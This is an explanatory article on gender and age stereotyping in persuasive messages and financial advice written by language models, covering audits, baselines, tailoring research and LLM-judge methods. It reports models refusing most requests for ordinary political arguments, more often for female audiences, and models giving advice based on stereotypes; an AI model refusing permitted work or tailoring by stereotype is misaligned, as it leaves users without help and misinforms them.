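# Social Bias in Persuasive Messages Written by Language Models

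## Language models, persuasive messages and social bias

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Many people now use language models to draft persuasive messages, such as an email asking a boss for a raise, a donation appeal or a campaign text about energy policy. Often the user says who the message is for, and the model adjusts its wording for that reader. The result is socially biased when the model bases those adjustments on a stereotype about the reader's group instead of facts about the reader.

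In *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.3 (Meta, December 2024) to write a persuasive message inviting a sibling to learn a new language with the sender. They made the request once for a "male" sibling and once for a "female" sibling, and gave the model no other information about the sibling. The message to the brother mentions a game-changer, a career, a challenge, a skill and a partner to practise with, while the message to the sister mentions love, quality time, fun and an exciting journey. These messages would poorly suit a brother who wants more time with his family or a sister who wants a job abroad.

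This pair of messages comes from an audit of 13 models, all of which differed in the same stereotypical direction. That consistency matters because models choose words partly at random, so the same request can produce different messages and a single pair could differ by chance.

### How a model comes to write such a message

*From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes how developers build a language model in stages, starting with pretraining. In this stage, the developer feeds the model an enormous amount of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, the model predicts the next token, compares its prediction with the actual token, and adjusts its internal numbers to make that token more probable next time. The trained model can then assign a probability to each token that might come next in a text. In the guide's example, a model might give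 8% to "participants", 6% to "women" and 5% to "men" after the phrase "The study found that".

A model trained this way tends to pick up social habits along with grammar, because both help it predict text. If people writing to their sisters mention fun more often than careers, learning that pattern improves the predictions, just as learning verb endings does. Nobody could read all the pretraining text to look for stereotypes. For Llama 3.3, it came to about 15 trillion tokens from publicly available sources, according to Meta's information page for the model, *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct* (2024).

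At this point the developer has a base model, which continues text but does not follow instructions. Given a request for a message to a sister, it might produce three more requests of the same kind. To fix this, the developer uses instruction tuning, which continues the next-token training on examples that pair an instruction with a good response. People wrote roughly 13,000 such examples for InstructGPT, an early instruction-tuned system. For Llama 3.3, Meta used public instruction datasets and more than 25 million synthetic examples, so software generated a good part of the material that taught the model to write on request.

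In preference tuning, which comes next, people rank several responses to the same request, and the developer adjusts the model to make the preferred kind of response more likely. Some developers first train a second network to predict the rankings and use its scores as a reward. Others adjust the model directly from the comparisons, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes several rounds of this direct method for the model family that includes Llama 3.3. This stage passes the rankers' own tastes and values on to the model. If they find a warm message to a woman more natural than a brisk one, the tuning will favour warmth towards women, though nobody intended it.

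The finished model then receives a user's request, usually with a system prompt, which is a standing instruction from whoever runs the software. Pauli and colleagues used a system prompt that cast the model as a skilled rhetorician "who knows how to persuade different target groups", and they asked for two or three sentences. That wording encourages the model to write differently for different groups, which matters when reading the sibling pair. But it doesn't indicate which group should get which appeal, so the direction of the difference came from somewhere else. They also sent every request separately. Because no request included both siblings, the model cannot have been exaggerating a contrast between them.

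### Tailoring, stereotypes and two kinds of language

Tailoring means changing a message to suit an individual reader or an audience group, which is a set of intended readers who share a trait such as gender or age. Advertisers and campaigners did this long before language models existed. Finer tailoring, which uses extensive data on people's age, sex, location and interests, is usually called microtargeting, as it is in *Who Gets Which Message?* (Islam, 2026).

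Tailoring a persuasive message to its recipient is not wrong in itself. For example, a sister who has said she wants to work in Lisbon should get the career argument. A stereotype is a belief that members of a group share a trait, which people apply to individuals without evidence about them. Hentschel, Heilman and Peus (2019), in *The Multiple Dimensions of Gender Stereotypes*, point out that such generalisations help people simplify what they see and predict what others will do. These generalisations also lead to faulty judgements when a person's qualities do not match the belief about the group.

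Models seem to have trouble telling personalization from stereotyping. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) compares how models that take spoken input respond to requests that call for adapting to the speaker's gender and to requests where gender is irrelevant. The models that adapted more on the first kind of request also tended to stereotype more on the second.

Psychologists describe much of the content of gender stereotypes in terms of agency and communion, a distinction that goes back to David Bakan's work in 1966. Agency concerns the pursuit of goals, which the traditional stereotype assigns to men, and communion concerns relationships, which it assigns to women. In text, agentic language is about competence, assertiveness, independence and results, while communal language is about warmth, care, relationships and togetherness. Researchers were already counting such words in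 job advertisements. *Towards gender-inclusive job postings* cites work in which advertisements for male-dominated jobs leaned more towards agentic words than those for female-dominated jobs.

In the sibling pair, "career", "challenge" and "skill" are agentic, and "love" and "quality time" are communal. "Partner to practise with" is harder to classify because it also refers to a relationship. Pauli and colleagues do not treat the categories as exclusive, and a message can be rich in both. Neither kind of language is worse than the other, and many brothers would prefer to hear about quality time. The worry is that a model will choose between the two kinds according to gender.

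The stereotype is less uniform than the two headings suggest. *Mapping gender stereotypes* divides agency into assertiveness, the drive towards a goal, and competence, the ability to reach it, and people's answers about the two now differ. Hentschel and colleagues asked 628 people in the United States, recruited from an online work platform, to describe men, women or themselves on a set of scales. Men and women both still gave stereotypical answers about communal traits. But neither sex rated men above women on instrumental competence, and female raters thought women less assertive than men but equally independent and equally competent as leaders. So a model that uses "skill" only for brothers reproduces a part of the stereotype that these raters did not endorse, at least when asked directly.

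### Speaking to a group, speaking about it, and taking a side

Reference letters that call women warm and men accomplished show bias in how a group is described to others, since an employer reads them to form a view of the applicant. In the sibling messages, the bias is in how a group is addressed, because the sister is the reader and her message leaves out the career argument.

Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification*, made this distinction for gender in text generally, separating the person being discussed, the addressee and the speaker. Their results suggest that the distinction matters for measurement. A classifier trained only on text about men and women averaged 70% accuracy in detecting the gender of the person being discussed, but 44% for the addressee. A classifier trained on all three roles reached 78% for the addressee. A tool built to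 find bias in reference letters may therefore do badly on messages like the sibling pair.

Some messages describe the group they address. Pauli and colleagues also asked Llama 3.3 for an argument against a carbon tax, once for a female audience and once for a male one. The version for women begins by describing women as understanding "the importance of budgeting" for their families, then discusses groceries, transport and single mothers. The version for men is a single sentence about job losses in male-dominated industries, with a suggestion to encourage green technology instead.

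Both versions oppose the tax, which is a slant on a public issue and separate from either kind of group bias. The user asked for this slant, and it is the same for both audiences, though the reasons differ. A model could also argue against carbon taxes in identical words to everyone who asked about them, which would be a political bias without an audience bias. Islam's study separates the two by fixing each message's position, for either fossil fuels or renewable energy, and varying the audience's gender and age. The same distinction applies to experiments on readers, where evidence that slanted text changes people's opinion of a tax is not evidence that stereotyped text changes what they believe about women.

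### Four baselines

Showing that a language model amplifies bias, and not only that its messages are biased, requires a baseline that the messages exceed. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, use the training data as the baseline. By their definition, a model amplifies bias when it makes certain predictions for some groups at a higher rate than the training data would lead one to expect. A model that matches a heavily skewed dataset is therefore biased but does not amplify bias. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) notes that removing the amplification only reduces the bias to the level of the data.

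Research on persuasive messages needs three further baselines. Suppose a user tells a model a sibling's gender and that the family runs a farm, then asks many times for the language-learning message. The model mentions careers in 70% of messages to brothers and 30% of messages to sisters, a gap of 40 percentage points. These numbers are invented.

| Baseline | Invented example |
|---|---|
| The training text | Messages in the training text mention careers to 60% of brothers and 40% of sisters, so the model has doubled a 20-point gap. |
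| Human-written messages | People who answer the same request mention careers to 75% of brothers and 30% of sisters, so the model's gap is 5 points smaller than theirs. |
| The same model with less context | Without the line about the farm, the model's own gap is 10 points, so the line has added 30. |
| The reader's earlier view | A reader rates brothers 5 points more ambitious than sisters on a 100-point scale before reading a batch of the messages, and 12 points more ambitious afterwards. |

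By these figures, the same messages are more biased than the first baseline but less biased than the second. The claim that the model amplifies stereotypes is therefore incomplete unless it names the baseline.

Each baseline has its own difficulty. Researchers can only use the training text as a baseline if they have access to it. The European Open Source AI Index's *Llama 3.3* entry lists that model's pretraining data as not disclosed or documented anywhere, so nobody outside Meta can check whether the sibling pair exaggerates what the model learned from. The comparison is possible with fully open models. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the data and intermediate versions of their model for every stage of training.

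A human baseline depends on who writes the messages. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) compares donation appeals by people and by language models. In one study the human writers wrote for several demographic groups, and in the other they wrote for their own group. Personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones only in the second study, probably because the writers knew their audience better. That result is about donations, not stereotypes, but the choice of writers seems to matter for stereotypes too. People may well rely on stereotypes more when writing for other groups than for their own, in which case a model would look less biased when compared with people writing for other groups.

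The less-context baseline is the easiest to obtain because it requires only the model. Islam compares messages generated from a request that gives only the position and the audience's gender and age with messages generated from a request that also gives a theme and a region. This comparison isolates the effect of the extra context, but it cannot show whether the messages generated without that context are fair.

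The reader's earlier view differs from the others because the quantity that grows is a person's belief. Measuring that belief requires an experiment with people, which text analysis cannot replace.

### From training text to reader

The training text, the message and the reader form a chain of three links, and evidence about one link does not establish the next.

A stereotype in the training text makes the same stereotype in the messages more likely, but later training can weaken or even reverse it. *How far can bias go?* (2024) found that the base version of an earlier OLMo model under-represented women in occupations more than its training text did, while the tuned versions substantially raised women's share. The source of a stereotype also can't be identified from the message alone. The phrase "quality time" in the sister's message might come from the pretraining text, the instruction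 examples, the people who ranked responses or the system prompt. Pauli and colleagues put the causes outside the scope of their study, along with which style persuades better and whom the difference harms.

How a message affects its reader is at least as uncertain, partly because "effect on the reader" covers different things. The sister may agree to take up Portuguese, and she may or may not also come away a little more convinced that careers are for brothers. A reader may also think well of a message without acting on it. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) discusses experiments with charity conversations in which changing a program's emotional language or apparent personality altered people's trust and empathy but did not consistently change what they donated. The evidence on tailoring is also mixed. In some studies, messages that fit the recipient's personality or values did better than generic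 ones, while other large studies found that targeting added little to a strong generic message.

An audit can therefore show that a model writes by stereotype without showing whether its messages change any reader's beliefs. Likewise, an experiment that found no change in readers' beliefs would not show that the messages were free of stereotypes. The model would still have given the sister and her brother different reasons based only on their gender.

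## Deciding when tailoring a message to a group is bias

A difference between two groups' messages can have a good reason behind it. Women live longer than men on average, so a pension adviser may fairly raise the cost of a long retirement more often with women. The same fact has no bearing on an invitation to learn Portuguese. Four questions help to separate tailoring of the fair kind from bias:

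1. Does the difference rest on a fact about the group that matters to the request?
2. Does that fact hold for most of the group's members, and for clearly fewer people outside it?
3. Does one group get weaker reasons or less information?
4. Would a reader object on seeing both versions?

Most mistakes in tailoring come from applying an accurate group average to one reader, and human advisers make them too. Eyting, Hett and colleagues found in *Unintended Discrimination in Financial Advice* that advisers rely too much on stereotypes about a client's group and too little on the client's own attitude to risk, so their advice suits the client less well. How large a majority must share a preference before a writer can assume it of one reader depends on how much harm a wrong guess would do and how easily the writer could ask. If the user has told the model what the reader wants, the model should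 give the group average very little weight.

Listing the reasons and facts in each message helps show whether one group's message leaves out something the other's includes. A missing price matters more than a warmer tone around the same facts. Asking whether readers would object is mainly a safeguard, because the person judging the messages may share the stereotype. The answer isn't decisive, since some readers object to fair differences and others are so used to a stereotype that they don't notice it.

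A difference between messages written for different groups is a stereotype if it isn't based on a relevant fact that is true of enough of the group, even if it does no harm. A difference with a sound basis can still be unfair if it leaves one group worse informed.

### Three hard cases

A leaflet inviting women to cervical screening is written for women because of anatomy, which is relevant to the request. That reason applies to nearly all the women who get the leaflet, and men lose nothing by not getting it. The writer can handle exceptions, such as women who have had the cervix removed and trans men who still have one, by addressing everyone who has a cervix. But suppose the model writes about bowel screening, which both sexes need, and gives men the survival figures while telling women to stay well for their families. Anatomy doesn't explain this difference, and women get less information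 about the same test.

A solar-panel message that asks older people to think of their grandchildren is harder to judge. Many older people have grandchildren and worry about the world they will live in. Many others have none, and a childless person of 40 may care just as much about the climate in 2080. The main test is whether the appeal replaces other content. Homeowners need the price, the yearly saving and the number of years before the panels pay for themselves, and a homeowner of 70 arguably needs these figures more than one of 40. If both get the figures and the older reader also gets a line about grandchildren, the message is a little presumptuous, but it is biased if that line replaces the figures.

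In the third case, an employee asks for an email requesting a pay rise and mentions that the boss is a woman. The model cuts the sales figures, thanks her for her support and replaces the request for 8% with a hope that they might talk. Islam found the same tendency in climate messages, where models used more warmth and hedging for women and for older people. No fact about female bosses justifies these changes, since a woman who sets salaries needs the same evidence as a man who does. The stereotype is about the boss, but it probably harms the employee more, because the employee enters the negotiation with a weaker case. If the employee knows that this particular boss dislikes blunt requests, they can ask for a softer email, and the tone is then based on her own preference.

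### The UK rule on gender stereotypes

Advertising regulators have had to make a similar distinction. Since June 2019 the UK's advertising codes have barred gender stereotypes that are likely to cause harm, or serious or widespread offence. An advertiser may still show a woman cleaning or a man doing DIY, but should not suggest that only one sex does these things. The Advertising Standards Authority, which enforces the codes, published its first rulings under the rule in August 2019 and banned two television advertisements. In one, for Philadelphia cheese, a restaurant's conveyor belt carries off two babies while their fathers are distracted by lunch. The other, for an electric Volkswagen, shows male astronauts and a male athlete, and later a woman sitting beside a pram.

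This rule requires only that harm be likely, so the regulator need not prove that an advertisement changed any viewer's beliefs. That standard also makes sense for language models, because the effect of one message on one reader may be too small to measure. But the rule is harder to apply to tailored messages. Any viewer of the Volkswagen film could see the contrast between the men and the woman, whereas a model sends the two versions to different people. The invitation to the sister in the opening example would probably be allowed if judged alone, because nothing in it suggests that careers are for men. Someone has to compare the two versions and judge them as if they were one advertisement. The rule also covers only gender, so it would not apply to the appeal to grandchildren.

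### Investment advice from GPT-4

Financial advice suits the four questions well, because researchers can sort recommendations by risk and can ask men and women what they would consider. Etgar, Oestreicher-Singer and Yahav (2024), in *Implicit bias in LLMs*, sent 2,400 requests for investment advice to GPT-4, implying each user's gender through a profession but never stating it. Every user was 30 years old and had $150,000 to invest. The researchers paired the professions by income: a pre-school teacher and a construction worker on $41,000 a year, a registered nurse and a web developer on $76,000, and a nurse practitioner and an engineering manager on $110,000.

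They sent each of the six requests 400 times and sorted the recommendations into 12 types. Both groups got about the same number of recommendations, but six of the types appeared at different rates for the two groups.

| Type of recommendation | Replies to feminine professions | Replies to masculine professions |
|---|---|---|
| Starting or investing in a business | 29.3% | 60.8% |
| Speculative investments, such as cryptocurrency | 20.9% | 48.8% |
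| Stocks and bonds | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| Seeing a financial adviser | 57.9% | 37.2% |
| Paying off debt | 24.6% | 14.7% |
| Insurance and health | 19.1% | 2.3% |

Etgar and colleagues asked 243 people who had studied finance or accounting to rate the risk of each type from 1 to 7. The three types that went more often to masculine professions averaged 5.28, and the three that went more often to feminine professions averaged 2.75. The raters mostly saw the first three as ways to gain something (89% of judgements), but they split almost evenly on whether the other three were ways to gain something or to avoid a loss. The risk averages exaggerate the gap in the advice because they give stocks and bonds, which nearly everyone was told to buy, the same weight as business ventures, and leave out the types that both groups got equally often.

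The study has much weaker evidence for its claims about tone. Etgar and colleagues describe the advice to feminine professions as simpler and more patronising. They base "simpler" on about four extra words in a reply of roughly 180, slightly more objective wording and fewer foreign words. The average score for patronising language was 0.0111 for feminine professions and 0.0109 for masculine ones, a gap of under 2%. Across 2,400 replies, a gap that small can be statistically significant even if no reader would notice it. The scoring program was also trained on news paragraphs about vulnerable communities, which are very different from investment advice.

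Nurses and web developers differ in more than gender, so the researchers repeated the $76,000 requests for male and female nurses and male and female web developers, with 400 replies for each. Being male raised the share of replies that suggested a business by 13.6 percentage points, and being a web developer raised it by 16.6. For speculative investments, profession mattered about twice as much as gender (15.0 points against 7.3). For insurance and health, gender made no reliable difference, which suggests that GPT-4 was mostly responding to nurses' line of work. The original comparison mixes gender with profession, but a good part of the gap in business and speculative advice remains after accounting for profession.

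GPT-4's two largest differences in risky advice, on business ventures and speculative investments, do not match any difference in what men and women wanted in a survey by Etgar and colleagues. The researchers asked 296 Americans how far they would consider each type of investment if they had $150,000, again on a scale from 1 to 7. Men and women differed on only three of the 12 types. Men were keener on diversification and on stocks and bonds, and women were keener on paying off debt. Their average ratings were close for business ventures (3.34 for men and 3.22 for women) and for speculative investments (2.66 for men and 2.72 for women).

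Even real differences between men and women are a weak basis for guessing one person's interests. Men averaged 5.38 on stocks and bonds and women 4.81, but individual answers varied widely within each sex. If the answers followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen woman would be more interested than a randomly chosen man about 39% of the time.

It is less clear that the advice was worse for women. Steering pre-school teachers away from cryptocurrency may have helped them, in which case the construction workers got the worse advice. The advice is biased either way, because GPT-4 based it on the kind of person who usually holds each user's job.

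### What the user asks and what the model assumes

The gap persists in models newer than GPT-4. Foltyn and Olsson (2026), in *The Worth of a “Wo”*, sent 33 models from five companies requests that differed only in the word "man" or "woman". The models advised women to put 1.8 percentage points less into equity funds (funds that hold shares). More detail about the investor narrowed the gap but did not close it, so the models seem to use gender partly as a stand-in for facts they lack.

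For *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset*, Mahajan (2026) collected 31,734 replies from GPT-4o to invented Indian users who made the same request. Women more often got advice about cautious saving, community support and basic financial literacy, while men more often got advice about investing and entrepreneurship. GPT-4o also assumed that the men started with more money. Mahajan notes that the direction of this assumption agrees with Indian survey data, so it may well be true on average. But it is still a guess about a particular woman's savings, and if the advice depends on them, the model could ask her.

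None of this shows how much of the gap in real use comes from the models, since men and women may also ask for different things. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) separates the two causes. A sample of US adults wrote requests for financial advice, and the researchers kept the 83% that did not reveal the writer's gender. They then added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random to the start of each request and sent it to GPT-5.2. Because the label was random, some women's requests were labeled "man" and some men's were labeled "woman", so the researchers could fit an equation with separate terms for the writer's real gender and the label. They compared only simulated people of similar age, income and employment.

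A request written by a woman lowered the recommended share of diversified equity by 0.96 percentage points, regardless of its label. The label "woman" lowered it by 0.54 points, regardless of who wrote the request. So about two-thirds of the combined gap came from what people wrote and one-third from the label. Race labels made essentially no difference.

Much of the two-thirds looks like fair tailoring, because women's requests more often mentioned debt and safe options such as certificates of deposit, and a model ought to answer the question it gets. Some of it may still be bias, since a model could guess the writer's gender from the style of a request, much as GPT-4 did from a profession. The one-third is easier to judge, because changing one word in the same request changed the answer. Half a percentage point is small in a single answer, but Foltyn and Olsson point out that even modest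 differences of this kind lead to lasting differences in returns.

### Does tailoring persuade better?

The evidence that tailoring works is mixed, and much of it concerns information about individuals, which is a better guide than a group label. It therefore gives only weak support to a marketer who accepts all of this but defends the softened email because it works. If a stereotyped message did get the employee the pay rise, the employee would have some reason to tolerate the stereotype, but that would not excuse leaving the boss badly informed.

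*Personalized to Persuade*, a 2026 study of trust in chatbots, describes three older strategies for tailoring. A writer can signal that the message is meant for this reader, give readers information about themselves, or match the content to whatever drives the reader's behaviour. Many studies that tailor by age or gender use none of these thoroughly. They frame the same goal with some background about the reader, which is not enough to know what would persuade that person.

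The best-known result in favour of tailoring comes from a debate experiment by Salvi and colleagues (2025). According to *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human debater in about two-thirds of trials when it had demographic details about its opponent. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites the same experiment as evidence that personalisation raises the odds of persuasion by 81.2%. That increase would turn an even chance into about 64%, which is close to two-thirds, so the figure appears to compare GPT-4 with human debaters. If so, it combines the effect of the personal details with any advantage GPT-4 would have had without them.

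Matz and colleagues (2024) also found a gain, and *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* lists their work among studies in which people rated personalised messages as more persuasive than generic ones. Such ratings don't show whether the messages changed people's minds. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, 2024) reviewed three experiments that measured people's attitudes after they read targeted or untargeted political messages from language models. None found a significant difference.

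According to *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Large Language Models for Targeted Political Messaging* (Behl and Zarbock, 2025), Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) likewise found that targeted and untargeted political messages both persuaded people, and that targeting gave no significant advantage. Behl and Zarbock ran their own experiment with 271 German speakers. They profiled each participant's politics using questions such as whether lower taxes matter more than the welfare state. GPT-4o wrote arguments against the participant's view on four issues, including nuclear power and a motorway speed limit. Some participants got arguments written for their own profile, some got arguments written for the opposite profile, and others got untargeted arguments.

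On a scale from 1 to 9, average agreement afterwards was 3.05 with the correct profile, 2.95 with the reversed one and 3.22 with no profile. The difference between the untargeted and correctly targeted arguments could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13). The experiment was small and did not measure how strongly people held their views beforehand, so it could have missed a modest benefit from targeting.

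*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a much larger experiment, did find an effect of personalisation. In it, 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The experiment tested three ways of personalising the conversation. The simplest gave the model the person's starting opinion and their written reasons for it. The other two used such information, plus nine facts such as age, gender and party, to train a model either to write replies or to choose the most persuasive one. On average, personalisation moved opinion by an extra 0.43 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point.

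Using people's own reasons to tailor messages made these models less than half a point more persuasive, so a bare gender label would presumably add even less. Telling the models to supply facts and evidence helped far more, shifting opinion by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. However, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. These results come from political conversations rather than salary negotiations, but they weaken the case for removing sales figures from an email to a female boss.

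The 2026 results are also mixed. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) reports that replies to hostile speech can be more persuasive when they are tailored to their context. The donation experiments in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* come closer to tailoring by group, because GPT-4.5 wrote each post for a profile of age, gender, politics and religiosity. Some participants saw a post written for their own profile, and others saw one written for an opposite profile. For example, a young, left-leaning, non-religious woman might see a post meant for an older, right-leaning, religious man.

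In the second of those experiments, people rated the model's correctly tailored posts at 4.93 out of 7 for persuasiveness, its generic posts at 4.94, and its posts written for the wrong profile at 4.55. The first experiment showed the same pattern. In the second experiment, people donated 11.1% of a ten-cent bonus after generic posts and 13.7% after correctly tailored ones, with human and model writers combined. A stereotype doesn't fit every reader, so a sender who relies on one risks persuading some readers less than a generic message would. The loss would probably be smaller when only one trait is wrong, since the mismatched posts got as many as four wrong.

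*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that explicitly used personalisation, so the evidence is still limited. None of the experiments described above varied the reader's gender alone, so they cannot show that a brother needs to hear about his career, or that hearing about her career would make a sister less likely to learn Portuguese.

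## Comparing messages that differ only in their audience

Researchers can test a model for audience bias with paired prompts, which are two requests that are identical except for one detail, such as the recipient's gender. If the replies differ in the same way across many pairs, that detail is probably affecting what the model writes. A single pair, such as a request for a message to a brother and another for a message to a sister, is weak evidence.

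### Building the pairs

Pauli and colleagues first had GPT-4.1 write short requests like those a user might make. They kept 150 requests for a persuasive message to one person, such as a coworker who might swap lunch shifts, and 150 for a political argument, such as the case for lowering the voting age to 16. The recipients of the personal messages are mostly friends, neighbours, siblings, partners, roommates, bosses, teachers and coworkers. The political requests cover both sides of each issue.

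The researchers then made two versions of every request. In the message requests, they put "female" or "male" before the recipient, as in "my female coworker". In the argument requests, they added that the text was "targeting a female audience" or a male one. A stereotyped difference is harder to excuse in the messages, because those requests only mention the recipient's gender, whereas a model that tailors its argument to women is partly doing what the user asked.

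Each model received 300 requests in two versions, for a total of 600. The 13 models came from five families (GPT, Llama, DeepSeek, Claude and Qwen). The newest, GPT-5, dates from August 2025, so the results may not hold for the models that most people use now.

### Scoring a pair

Reading thousands of message pairs by hand would be slow, so Pauli and colleagues used GPT-4o as a model judge, which is a language model that scores text written by a language model. Scoring 150 pairs cost little more than a dollar.

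GPT-4o compared the two texts in each pair on 19 categories of persuasive language, giving each category a whole number from −3 to 3. A positive score means the first text has more of the quality, and a negative score means the second has more. The instructions label the texts only as A and B and do not mention gender. They tell GPT-4o to avoid zero where possible and to pick one text as "slightly more" if there is any minor difference.

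Model judges can favour a text because of its position, so GPT-4o scored every pair twice, once in each order. Let *a* be the score with the women's version first and *b* the score with the men's version first. The order-corrected score for the pair is

$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}(a - b)$$

A positive *b* means that the men's version has more of the quality. The minus sign reverses this, so a positive *s* always means that the women's version has more.

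In one pair, written by Llama 3.3, the sender asks a friend to donate to a charity. In the message to a woman, the sender offers to be "forever grateful", praises her "generosity and compassion" and looks forward to a brighter future they can create together. In the message to a man, the sender opens with "As someone I respect" and calls a donation "a powerful way" to make a positive impact. Suppose the judge scored three of the categories as follows (the scores are invented).

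| Category | Women's version first (*a*) | Men's version first (*b*) | Corrected score (*s*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communal | 2 | −1 | 1.5 |
| Agentic | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Polite | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The judge rates the message to the woman as more communal in both presentation orders, though by different amounts, and the correction averages the two scores. It also rates the message to the man as more agentic in both orders, but it rates whichever message comes first as more polite, so the two politeness scores cancel out.

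The next step is to average the corrected scores over all *n* pairs, separately for each category *j*:

$$D_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_{ij}$$

If the communal scores of 150 pairs added up to 30, the mean difference would be 0.2. Pauli and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to decide whether a mean difference could be due to chance. The test ranks the scores by size, then compares the ranks of scores favouring one gender with the ranks of those favouring the other.

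Finally, they added up the mean differences for the 19 categories, ignoring their signs, to get a total gap for each model:

$$G = \sum_{j=1}^{19} |D_j|$$

Ignoring the signs of the differences stops a communal lean towards women from cancelling an agentic lean towards men. For example, mean differences of 0.2, −0.15 and 0.02 in the table's three categories would add 0.37 to the total.

### What the models wrote for women and men

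Every model's output differed by gender in the stereotypical direction. The table lists the 19 categories and shows which tended to score higher for each gender, in both messages and arguments.

| Group of categories | Higher for women | Higher for men | No consistent difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhetorical appeals | emotion | logic | credibility |
| Principles of persuasion | liking | | reciprocity, commitment, authority, scarcity, social proof |
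| Orientation | communal | agentic | |
| Goals of the exchange | relational | instrumental (getting something done) | identity (such as saving face) |
| Tone | polite, affectionate | direct | formal, playful |

Nine of the categories show no consistent pattern, so the models were not simply writing more persuasively for one gender. The differences that do appear are tendencies with many exceptions. Llama 3.3's largest mean differences were around 0.2 for messages and 0.6 for arguments. If every pair scored either 1 or −1 on communal language, a mean of 0.2 would indicate that the women's version was more communal in 90 of 150 pairs and the men's version in the other 60. A mean of 0.6 would correspond to a split of 120 to 30. The larger differences in the arguments make sense, since those requests told the model to target a gender.

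The total gaps ran from roughly 2 to 4 points. On messages, DeepSeek-R1 had the largest gap and Qwen2.5 the smallest. GPT-5's gap was significantly larger than that of the older GPT-4.1, so newer models are not reliably less biased by this measure. The researchers also checked whether wordier models had larger gaps, because longer replies give a judge more to compare. They found no significant relationship for messages (correlation 0.115, 13 models) or arguments (correlation 0.43, ten models), but with so few models they could easily have missed a moderate one.

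The argument results cover only ten models because the other three refused too many of the requests. GPT-5 refused 77.0%, GPT-5 mini 58.7% and Claude Opus 4.1 43.0%. All three refused more often when the audience was female. GPT-5, for example, refused 84.7% of requests for a female audience and 69.3% for a male one. Refusing one audience more often is also a difference in treatment, arguably a larger one than a change of tone, but the judge's scores don't reflect it because there is no text to score. Pauli and colleagues also dropped ten requests that at least one of the remaining models had not answered properly, so that all ten models had the same set. Several of the dropped requests were about gender quotas, same-sex marriage or gender-neutral bathrooms, so the argument results leave out some of the topics on which an audience's gender might matter most.

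Pauli and colleagues also asked GPT-5 mini to answer in 15 languages besides English, including Chinese, Danish, Khmer, Turkish and Uzbek. They kept the requests in English so that only the language of the reply changed. The same categories leaned towards the same gender across the languages. The gap was largest in Chinese, where it was significantly larger than in every other language except English. The size of the gap did not correlate with gender inequality in the country where the language is mainly spoken, as measured by the United Nations' Gender Inequality Index.

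That last result is weaker than it looks, because GPT-4o, which scored the replies, may read some languages better than others. When the researchers had the replies translated into English and scored again, the gap usually changed by 2% to 14%, but for Vietnamese by 52%. Vietnamese had the smallest gap, which may be partly due to GPT-4o's scoring. All of these replies came from one model, whose behavior may well come mostly from English text.

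### Checking the judge

These results depend on GPT-4o's scores, which sometimes changed when the two texts swapped places. The scores were consistent 75.2% of the time for Llama 3.3's messages and 80.9% for its arguments. Averaging the scores from both orders removes a steady bias toward one position, but not random error.

The instruction to avoid zero is also a concern because it pushes the judge to choose even when two texts are nearly equal. Random choices would mostly cancel out over 150 pairs, but choices based on a stereotype would not. GPT-4o still used zero, finding no difference in any category for 6.0% of the message pairs, and for 23.3% of pairs in a separate experiment where the requests gave either an honest or a pretended reason.

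Pauli and colleagues checked the judge in four ways, all on texts by Llama 3.3. First, they replaced GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-72B and compared the 19 mean differences from each judge using a rank correlation. A value of 1 would mean that both judges put the categories in the same order, from leaning most towards women to leaning most towards men. The correlation was 0.852 for messages and 0.814 for arguments. The pattern is therefore not specific to GPT-4o, although two models that learned from similar text could share a stereotype.

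They also replaced gendered words in the texts with neutral ones, such as "human" for "woman", and had GPT-4o score the texts again. The new results correlated with the old at 0.991 for messages and 0.987 for arguments. The correlation for messages means little, since only 11% of the women's messages and 13% of the men's had contained a gendered word. The correlation for arguments is more informative, because 98% of the women's arguments and 73% of the men's had contained one.

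Even so, this kind of correlation would still be 1 if neutral wording halved every difference, so it is better evidence for the pattern of the results than for their size. A judge could also guess the audience from the content. In one pair about the voting age, the women's version mentions reproductive rights and the men's version mentions working and paying taxes.

The human check used simpler questions, because few people would score 19 categories for hundreds of pairs. Raters chose which text in each pair was warmer, more emotional or more focused on togetherness, and which was more practical, direct or focused on goals. Each pair of messages got two ratings from a group of seven volunteers, and each pair of arguments got three from a group of 11 paid workers. Over the whole set, raters significantly more often chose the versions written for women as warmer and those written for men as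 more practical.

However, the raters showed little agreement on individual pairs. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was as low as 0.09. (The researchers give the highest value as 20.2, which is impossible on this scale and is presumably a misprint for 0.202.) A score for a single message is therefore unreliable, even if the average over 150 pairs is useful. The raters may also have relied on stereotypes. Nearly all of the arguments addressed to women contained words such as "women", and a rater who expects an appeal to women to be emotional may rate it as emotional.

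The last check was a count of the words that were most typical of each version. It needs no judge, and it supports the argument results fairly well:

| Word in the arguments | Uses in women's versions | Uses in men's versions |
|---|---|---|
| family | 62 | 32 |
| child | 31 | 4 |
| understand | 33 | 5 |
| empower | 35 | 4 |
| innovation | 2 | 27 |
| freedom | 14 | 35 |
| individual | 15 | 35 |

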